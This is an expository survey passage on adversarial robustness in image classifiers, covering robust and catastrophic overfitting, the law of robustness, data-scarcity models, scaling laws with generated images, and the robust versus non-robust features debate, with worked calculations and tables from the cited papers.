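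### The objection from transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples can transfer even between networks trained on different images. If a network's weaknesses came from how it happened to fit its own training images, a change designed to fool it should affect an independently trained network about as much as random noise does.

Memorising the same wrong labels could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on the same images, but not between networks trained on different images. Separate networks may still tilt their boundaries along the same low-variance directions, because those directions are a property of the data. But transfer also requires the networks to tilt the same way along them, and if accidents of the sample decide the tilt, the boundaries should often tilt in opposite ways. If they consistently tilt the same way, something in the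 data must be causing it, and the problem should not be called overfitting. Transfer is only partial, though, so accidents of fit could still account for the adversarial examples that do not transfer.

### Robust overfitting

Direct measurements support the claim about adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks against PGD and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The table compares the highest robust accuracy with the average over the last five epochs.

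| Dataset and budget (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

Under ℓ2 attacks, the drop ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures come from further training of networks that others had released, and they fluctuated a good deal. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell while robust training accuracy kept rising. Clean test accuracy did not reveal this decline, because it rose slightly, from 86.1% at the peak to 86.6% at the end of training.

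The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. Using the test images to choose that point would be a form of cheating, so Rice and colleagues also tried choosing it with 1,000 images held out from the training set. With a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the best point on the test set. The usual remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. The common penalty on squared weights finished at 44.8%, cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, at 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, at 50.9%. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone.

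Rice and colleagues also claim that early stopping lets plain adversarial training match virtually all the gains of the newer algorithms of the time. Their closest comparison was with TRADES, using the same architecture and attack. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, while the published result for TRADES was 56.6%. That TRADES result also depended on stopping early, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. TRADES is nine points ahead of the network of Madry and colleagues on RobustBench, but much of that gap probably comes from when training stopped, so it is weak evidence for the TRADES loss.

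A network can overfit in this sense without being too large. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, longer training hurt robust accuracy at every network width, but the widest networks still had the best robust accuracy.

### Why robustness falls late in training

One explanation is that the labels of altered images are effectively noisy. An attack moves a picture of a cat towards "dog", but the training label still gives "cat" a probability of 100%. A network trained to near-zero loss has to match that certainty, and may do so by memorising details of the individual picture.

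Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, traced the problem to particular training images. They trained 60 robust networks of the same design, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at the point in training when it was most robust. With ResNet-18, a fairly small network, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images. For a larger WideResNet the number was 1,559, so most of the 5,217 images are not simply mislabelled or corrupt. The smaller network seems unable to represent the features that would identify them robustly. Lee and Chung prove for a simplified two-layer network that confident labels on such images force the network to memorise noise, which eventually outweighs the robust pattern it has learned.

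The matching remedy is soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes. They often come from a teacher, an already trained network whose answers the new network, the student, learns to copy. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, report a case on CIFAR-10 where soft labels raise performance from 41% to 48%. However, Lee and Chung found that a teacher saved when it was most robust reduced overfitting, while the same network saved at the end of training made it worse. A more robust teacher can also do harm if it is confident about images that the student cannot learn.

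Wei and colleagues explain the benefit of soft labels differently. Some classes share features, as cars and trucks share wheels. Wheels help to separate a car from the eight other classes in CIFAR-10, but they also raise the score for "truck", and training with hard labels penalises any probability given to "truck". Early in training, the benefit of using wheels outweighs this penalty. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels, but this makes it easier to fool on new images.

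To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature in the last layer contributed to the score for the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions for each class and compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is high when two classes rely on the same features. In a 200-epoch run, the similarity rose until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and was much lower by the end. It hardly fell when they trained with soft labels from a teacher model. The timing fits their explanation well, but soft labels change many things at once, so the loss of shared features could be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause.

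Another line of work looks at the network's weights, which may settle late in training in a sharp minimum, where the training loss is low but a slight shift in the weights raises it steeply. On this view, such a solution depends too closely on the exact training images. Weight averaging counters this by keeping a running average of the weights over many updates, which tends to lie nearer the middle of a low-loss region. Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, then computes the update from the shifted weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation uses the same idea in ordinary training. RobustBench scores do not isolate what weight averaging contributes.

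### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure that can occur in training with a one-step attack, is a different problem despite its similar name. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that finished training with 76.62% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0.00% under PGD. At its best, the same run had reached 26.01% under PGD.

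Catastrophic overfitting shows up even on the training images when the attack is stronger, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on new images, under the same attack. Rice and colleagues showed that the two can occur separately. They made the step of a one-step attack small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still gradually fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. One-step changes to images of the same class come to share a pattern, and the network learns to recognise the class partly from that pattern. PGD produces different changes, so the pattern no longer helps the network recognise the class. Lin (2025) offers one of several competing explanations in the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial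 Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describing pseudo-robust shortcuts and disrupting them by perturbing the weights. Lin also argues that in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting alike, the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly. That may well be true, but early stopping or a stronger training attack will not help equally with each.

### The law of robustness

The law of robustness, a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, connects fitting noise to network size. It concerns the Lipschitz constant L, the highest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. When L is small, small perturbations have small effects on the output.

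The argument runs roughly as follows. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, provided the data are spread out in a suitable way, as Gaussian data are. The chance that any particular smooth function matches n noisy labels is therefore tiny, about e^(−nd/L²), where d is the number of input values. A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p has to be at least about nd/L², which gives

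L ≳ √(nd/p)

A network therefore needs on the order of nd parameters to fit noisy data with L close to 1, whereas about n are enough to fit the labels if the network doesn't have to be smooth. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula leaves out constants and real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

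The law leaves open whether a network that is robust on its training images will also be robust on new ones, and Bubeck and Sellke named this as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address it for squared loss. Let σ² be the part of the loss that comes from label noise and that no model can avoid on new data, R the clean training loss, and ρ the attacker's budget. They prove that

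robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

Suppose a network fits its training data perfectly, so R = 0, with L = 1, ρ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.04. Its robust training loss is then at most 0.01, but its robust test loss is at least 0.04. If the network still fits the noise, making it smoother cannot close this gap and instead raises the gap's guaranteed minimum. This agrees with Rice and colleagues, who found that wider networks were more robust but still overfitted.

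More and colleagues then ask whether considering robust loss changes how steep a network must be. It makes no difference across all functions with a given Lipschitz constant L, because the lower bound on L still grows as n^(1/d), as other researchers had found for general data. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound barely constrains the network in practice. But when they consider only functions with low loss, the bound does depend on the attacker's budget.

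These results describe what a network needs to fit noisy data smoothly, but they do not show that training will find such a fit. A network with enough parameters can still fit the same data steeply.

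## The view that the training data is at fault

A network of any size can learn only from the information in its training examples. People who blame the data think the standard datasets contain too little information to train a robust classifier. Some say there are too few images, while others blame ambiguous images or unrealistic computer-generated ones.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but classified only 47% of the test images correctly under attack. On MNIST the training and test results were close, with robust test accuracy around 90%. The gap between training and test results on CIFAR-10 counts as overfitting, but it would also appear if 50,000 training images were too few. To see how many examples robustness takes, Schmidt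 and colleagues then analysed a case simple enough for an exact calculation.

### Two Gaussian clouds

In their model, an example consists of d numbers and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The numbers are

x = yμ + noise

Here μ is a fixed vector of d numbers that the learner doesn't know, and the noise added to each number is independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. The two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ. The Euclidean length of μ is √d, so a typical entry has size 1. Because σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), each number in an example is mostly noise when d is large. A learner can multiply each example by its label and use the average, w, as the weights of a linear classifier.

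If the constant in front of d^(1/4) is small enough, using a single example without averaging gives a clean error of at most 1% with high probability. A robust error of at most 1% takes on the order of ε²√d examples for budgets between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼. With fewer than on the order of ε²√d / log d examples, no method, linear or not, achieves a robust error appreciably better than guessing. The data needed for robustness therefore grows roughly as the square root of the dimension, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy.

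Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write out both errors for a linear classifier in this model:

clean error = Q( w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂) )

robust error = Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and ε‖w‖₁ is the same penalty as in the linear case of robust training. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every entry of μ is +1 or −1, σ is 6.5, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.5, a quarter of the distance between the class averages for that input.

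| Weights | t, clean | Clean error | t, under attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 2.34 | 1.0% | −3.80 | over 99.9% |
| Average of 19 examples | 8.57 | practically 0 | 2.37 | 0.9% |
| μ itself | 15.38 | practically 0 | 7.69 | practically 0 |

Using μ as the weights gives a robust classifier, but a single example isn't enough to find μ, because the resulting w is mostly noise. The attacker gains from every weight, including those that come from noise, while only the part of w that points along μ helps the classifier. Averaging more examples removes the noise and with it most of the attacker's advantage.

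The proof that every method needs many examples shows that, with too few, an attacker can cancel what the learner has learned about μ. Suppose each entry of μ comes from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of μ is z, the average w shrunk towards zero. As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples come from a cloud centred on z, and new negative ones from an equally wide cloud centred on −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both clouds are then identical and centred on zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

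When n is small, the entries of z are typically about √n/σ in size, and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works as long as n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). Since σ² grows as √d, this bound does too, apart from the logarithm.

With 10,000 inputs, the logarithm makes the bound too weak to rule out a method that needs fewer examples than averaging does. With a million inputs, and σ raised to 20.6 to match, one example still gives a clean error of about 1%, but any method trained on only four examples has an expected robust error of at least 39%.

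The attacker's shift z is the same for every classifier trained on those examples, so adversarial examples in this model also transfer between those classifiers. But z depends on the training sample, so the proof does not directly explain transfer between networks trained on different images.

### When the gap closes

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every input is +1 or −1 and matches its class slightly more often than not. As before, one training example is enough for low error on unperturbed data, and linear classifiers need on the order of √d examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each input back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it is robust after one example. The amount of data needed for robustness therefore depends on the kind of data and on what the designer builds into the classifier.

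Thresholding also worked on MNIST, whose digits are almost pure black and white. Networks with a fixed thresholding layer at the front needed far fewer training images to become robust. Against perturbations of up to 0.1, even ordinary training with this layer came close to the best results of the time. On CIFAR-10, whose colours vary continuously, thresholding made no significant difference.

When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large parts of three image collections, the networks needed far more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a collection of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, where clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The experiments support the qualitative claim but do not test the √d rate, because the researchers varied the number of images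 and not the dimension. They add that the theorem may not apply to real images if the noise is much smaller than in the model, or if the learner has useful prior knowledge, such as the assumptions that engineers build into convolutional networks.

### Images without labels

Labelling images is expensive, but in the two-cloud model most of the extra examples don't need labels. Carmon and colleagues proved this for self-training, in which a first classifier, built from a few labelled examples, guesses labels for the rest. The learner then averages those examples using the guessed labels. Wrong guesses cancel some of the right ones, but if the first classifier is wrong at most a third of the time, enough signal remains and the noise still averages out. In the example with 10,000 inputs, one labelled example gives guesses that are 99% correct, and about 20 unlabelled examples then reduce the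 robust error to about 1%.

Self-training needs more unlabelled examples when some of them are irrelevant. If only half belong to the two clouds and the rest are noise, it needs twice as many relevant examples, and therefore four times as many in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 itself was drawn. A classifier selected the 50,000 most suitable images for each of the ten classes, and they removed any that were close to a test image. Their robust self-training had three steps:

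1. They trained a network in the ordinary way on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. This network assigned labels to the 500,000 new images.
3. They trained a second network on all 550,000 images with the TRADES loss.

The second network reached 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network, and its clean accuracy was nearly five points higher. Later tests with AutoAttack lowered both robust accuracies, but the second network still led by about six and a half points. The extra images also raised the certified accuracy of networks trained for randomised smoothing by 3 to 5 points. A weak attack cannot explain that gain, because the certificate doesn't depend on an attack.

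SVHN allowed a cleaner comparison, because its extra images have labels that the researchers could either use or hide. Under attacks of up to 4/255, the results were:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 without labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Here the additional images raised robust accuracy by more than ten points with the same training objective, and their true labels added only 0.4 points. This is strong evidence that a shortage of images limits robust training. Returns diminished on CIFAR-10, where 100,000 additional images gave about half the gain of 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that imperfect tuning makes this trend uncertain. Standard ways of altering existing images to add variety, such as cutout, brought essentially no gain.

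Extra data did not make ordinary training robust. When Carmon and colleagues trained on the same 550,000 images with the ordinary loss, clean accuracy rose to 96.4% but robust accuracy was 0%. This differs seriously from the two-cloud model, where averaging, an ordinary learning rule with no attacker in it, becomes robust once it has enough examples because the most accurate direction, μ, is also a robust one. In photographs, ordinary training evidently finds other ways to be accurate. Scarce data can explain why robust training falls short, but this experiment gives no evidence that it explains why ordinary networks are vulnerable.

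### Low-quality examples

More images do not always help, and some may do harm. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, scored each training image by its learning stability, the share of training epochs in which the network classifies it correctly under attack:

s(x) = (number of epochs t with fₜ(x + δ) = y) / T

Here fₜ is the network at epoch t, δ is the attacker's change and T is the total number of epochs. An image that the network classifies correctly under attack in 120 of 160 epochs scores 0.75. The scores depend on the length of training, so Dong and colleagues used only the ranking, averaged over ten runs. Rankings from different random seeds, training methods and architectures largely agreed. Dong and colleagues call the lowest-ranked images low-quality examples. These images tend to be ambiguous, and their labels often fit poorly, but most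 are not simply mislabelled.

They then removed more and more training images, either at random or starting with the lowest-ranked, and trained a new network from scratch each time. Random removal quickly reduced robust accuracy. When they removed the lowest-ranked images first, PGD training lost less than one point with up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) gone.

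Robust overfitting also disappeared on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy no longer fell late in training after the lowest-ranked 30% of images were removed, or 50% with TRADES. Removing the same number of images at random did not prevent the decline, so a smaller training set alone does not explain the effect. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a low score means that the network classified an image correctly under attack in few epochs, often only late in training, and robust overfitting occurs when the network fits such images late. The score therefore selects images by nearly the same behaviour it is meant to explain. Still, the experiment shows that robust overfitting depends on these particular images.

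The loss of clean accuracy from robust training also shrank. When only the top-ranked 10% of images remained, ordinary and adversarial training reached similar clean accuracy on all three collections. But ordinary training benefits from hard images, so the gap probably narrowed partly because removing them made ordinary training less accurate.

Dong and colleagues found that training methods that give extra weight to low-quality images can produce misleading results. One such method, GAIRAT, had 59.51% robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, 7.44 points more than plain adversarial training. But under AutoAttack it had 32.34%, compared with 48.12% for plain adversarial training.

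Discarding images does little to improve robustness. When Dong and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 20% of CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 48.12% to 48.24% with PGD training and from 48.18% to 49.35% with TRADES, while clean accuracy fell by 1.7 and 3.6 points respectively. The benefit shrank as networks got larger, and removal harmed a WideResNet-34-10. Dong and colleagues present removal only as a way to study the problem. An image's quality in this sense depends partly on the network, which is consistent with Lee and Chung's finding that a larger network can learn many of the images that a ResNet-18 cannot.

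### A scaling law for generated images

Generative models can supply as many training images as a laboratory needs, so computation and image quality become the limits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on both. They rated image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images using the features of an image-recognition network. An FID of zero means the two sets match on those statistics.

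Their generators start from noise and turn it into a picture in steps. Running the same generator, EDM, with fewer steps gave them worse images from the same source. With two newer generators, this made seven sources:

| Generator | Steps | FID | Images generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 million |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 million |
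| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 million |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 million |
| Discriminator Guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 100 million |

They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million of these images, in more than 230 runs, always with TRADES and a budget of 8/255. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss L on attacked test images:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89·(1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48·(1 + F)^0.16

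N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F their FID. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but halving either term takes about 18 to 20 times as many parameters or images. Only better images can lower the last term. Worse images raise it and shrink the part of the loss that additional images can remove. The formula predicted results for two image sources left out of the fit, but it fitted poorly when Bartoldson and colleagues included the worst source, so they also tried a more complicated formula.

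The law helped to produce better networks by suggesting that the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. The best of the new networks has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images during training, including repeats. One in eight of these images was a real CIFAR-10 photograph. This network scored 73.71%, the best supported figure on RobustBench.

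For a network of that size and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, totalling 0.70. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss L to accuracy with the linear formula 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, which gives about 74%. (The formula predicts accuracy under an attack slightly weaker than AutoAttack. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one point lower.) The third term, which neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce, therefore makes up four-fifths of the remaining loss.

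With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, L falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off near 90%. With images no better than today's best source, the limit is about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% too, and estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips, and nearly a billion times the computation used for their record network.

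These limits lie far outside the measured range and depend on the formula. The more complicated version gives a lowest possible loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 87% on the same line. Both formulas also assume TRADES and WideResNets, so a better training method or architecture could change the constants. Later progress has been slow, which is consistent with the law. The transformer that Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 scores only about one point higher than the 73.71% network.

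### Images whose label no longer fits

The limit may be below 100% because some changes within the budget make an image of a horse look like a dog to people. A classifier that answers "dog" then gives the same answer a person would, but the test counts it as wrong. Researchers chose the budget of 8/255 on the assumption that this doesn't happen.

To check, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their research group labelled the altered versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then did the same for the originals. On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, while GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 altered test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

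Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, and the images often show a clear object of the wrong class. In the rest, no object is clearly recognisable. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

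The study makes it hard to maintain that every change within 8/255 preserves the label, but it is much weaker evidence for a limit of 90%. The raters were a small and unusual group: three colleagues of the researchers, who were familiar with CIFAR-10 and knew that the pictures had been altered. The threshold for validity is also a matter of choice. The attack doesn't account for all of the human error either, because the raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. People would therefore still fall three or four points short of a perfect score without any attacker, compared with roughly ten points in the study.

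The attack also searched for changes that would fool one particular network. Another classifier would face a different set of altered images, perhaps with more or fewer invalid ones. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks are especially likely to fool people. No one attacked the human raters directly, so the 90.46% figure does not measure human robustness. Its agreement with the scaling law could be partly a coincidence, especially since the law's limit shifts by three points depending on the formula chosen. A larger study with outside raters and several robust networks could settle how many images are invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues have put some of their images into a public online quiz.

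Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a ten-step PGD attack, like those used in training, that turns a picture of a horse into one people could take for either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would still label it "horse". When Dong and colleagues attacked training images at twice the usual budget, the lowest-ranked images took on recognisable features of the wrong class, while the highest-ranked still clearly showed the right one. For images like the lowest-ranked ones, generating more data with the same fixed budget would only add more examples with the wrong label. An experiment by Wang and colleagues with images near the decision boundary also suggests that adapting the budget to each image might work better.

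## The view that models rely on the wrong features

In the experiment by Carmon and colleagues, adding half a million images to ordinary training did not make the network robust. People who blame the features say the network still relied on patterns that predict the label on both training and new images, but that a small change can reverse. Extra images contain the same patterns, so more data does not train a network to stop using them.

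### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this view its standard definitions. They consider two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, for example a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

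E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the link to the label survives the worst change in the attacker's set S:

E[ min over δ ∈ S of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even at γ = 0, which means that the attacker can, on average, make it point to the wrong class.

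Suppose, for example, that a pixel averages 3 brightness steps above its mean in one class and 3 below in the other, and its overall standard deviation is 60 steps. Its usefulness is 3/60 = 0.05. With a perturbation budget of 8 steps, its worst-case usefulness is (3 − 8)/60, or about −0.08. The pixel is therefore useful but non-robust, which matches the rule of thumb from the linear case of robust training.

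In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor furriness over an equally useful pattern that people can't see. This much agrees with the view that blames the training objective. But this view also claims that ordinary image collections contain many useful non-robust features and that networks depend on them.

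### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already built a simple model in which such features determine the classifier's predictions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. For example, d could be 10,000 and η could be 0.03.

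A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can change the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which drops the accuracy of the average to 0.13%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone stays at 95% accuracy.

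Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes this choice. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is at most δ, then for a budget of at least 2η

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of unaltered examples, so a classifier with 1% clean error has to get at least four-fifths of those right by relying on the weak features. But when the attacker shifts the weak features in an example whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier relies on the weak features again and misclassifies the example.

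More data cannot help here, because the bound applies even to a learner who knows the distribution exactly. It does help in the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues, mainly because the attacker's budget is smaller there. The attacker here can move each weak feature by the full distance between the class averages, compared with a quarter of that distance in the worked example for the two clouds.

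In this model, the training objective affects which features the classifier relies on. Tsipras and colleagues show that when the weak features are slightly more informative (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000), a standard linear classifier that minimises ordinary loss has above 99% clean accuracy but below 1% robust accuracy. If it minimises the worst-case loss instead, it relies on the strong feature and has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

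The model also explains why attacks transfer between classifiers, which is hard to explain by overfitting. Classifiers trained on separate samples from this distribution all learn to use the weak features in the same direction, so an attack that pushes each weak feature towards −y fools them all.

Tsipras and colleagues tested this idea with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while robust training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. They then trained an ordinary classifier on only the well-correlated pixels, and it was robust without adversarial training. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is good evidence for linear classifiers, because the training method stayed the same and only the available features changed.

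### What the model implies for the trade-off

If photographs resemble this model, part of the clean accuracy lost in robust training can never be recovered. Some evidence fits this view. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy when networks were trained on the full datasets. On small samples it could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, as one would expect from extra variety in the training images. The loss therefore does not seem to come from having too few images.

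Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attacker in the model does not produce proper adversarial examples. A calculation supports their objection. Suppose an example of class +1 has a correct strong feature, and the attacker moves the average of the weak features to −0.03. The strong feature gives odds of 19 to 1 for +1, but the weak features give odds of about 66 million to 1 for −1. The combined odds are more than three million to one for −1, so the attacker has changed the correct answer under the model's distribution.

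A defender of this view can reply that people decide the correct label for a photograph, and people don't see the weak features. A photograph of a cat should therefore be labelled "cat" even if it contains faint features statistically associated with dogs. This reply works, but the trade-off between accuracy and robustness then depends on whether the features people do see are sometimes wrong, as the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. If visible features were enough to classify every photograph, a network could in principle be fully accurate and robust.

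*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that in standard image collections, images of different classes lie close together so rarely that no such cases turn up in the test sets. A classifier could therefore be correct everywhere inside the attacker's budget, and the paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. But training may not find such a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-feature dataset for which a perfectly accurate and robust boundary exists, yet training with any standard loss leads to one that is accurate but fragile. Tsipras and colleagues make a similar point about real networks, which may get some of their accuracy from non-robust features and lose it when robust training rules those features out. The model therefore gives a plausible reason for the observed loss of clean accuracy without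 proving that the loss is unavoidable for photographs.

### The robust dataset and its control

Deep networks learn their own features, so nobody can simply delete the weak ones as in the MNIST experiment. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter the data instead. For CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 against ℓ2 changes of size up to 0.5.
2. For each training image, say a cat, they recorded the activations in the layer just before the network's scores. They treated these activations as the features that the network uses.
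3. They picked another training image at random, perhaps a truck, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the cat.
4. They labelled the result "cat" and added it to a new dataset.
5. They trained a fresh network on this dataset in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so any feature that the robust network ignores should carry no information about the label in the new dataset. A network trained on that dataset in the ordinary way should not learn to use such a feature.

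As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated all the steps with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, with attacks measured by their ℓ2 size.

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
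| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust control | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ilyas and colleagues used the robust dataset to try to rule out the idea that ordinary training yields a fragile network whatever the data. They used the control, whose images are just as artificial, to check that the robustness did not come from the procedure for making the images. They also considered whether the new images merely encode the weights of the network that produced them, but they got the same results when they trained a network with a different architecture.

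Of the experiments on deep networks so far, this one comes closest to changing only the supposed cause, but the effect is partial. Under attacks of size 0.25, the fresh network has 48% robust accuracy, while the robust network used to make the dataset has 82%. Some of the shortfall is overfitting, because the fresh network scores 77.33% under attack on its own training images and 62.49% on new images made in the same way. The rest is because the original test images differ from the artificial ones. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked the network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a different loss function, and accuracy levelled off at about 48%. These tests predate AutoAttack, however, and later researchers have disputed the result.

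### Two datasets with wrong labels

The robust dataset suggests that removing certain features makes a network more robust, but it doesn't show that those features were useful for classifying ordinary photographs. They might have been accidents of the training set, as the overfitting view holds. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built two more datasets in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person.

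For the first, they chose a new random label for each training image. They then altered the image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, until an ordinary network gave it the new label, and stored the altered image under that label. A picture that still looks like a cat might carry the label "ship", so the label can be predicted only from the small change and not from what people see. If such changes exploited only the quirks of one network, a second network trained on these images might fit them but would do no better than chance on ordinary ones.

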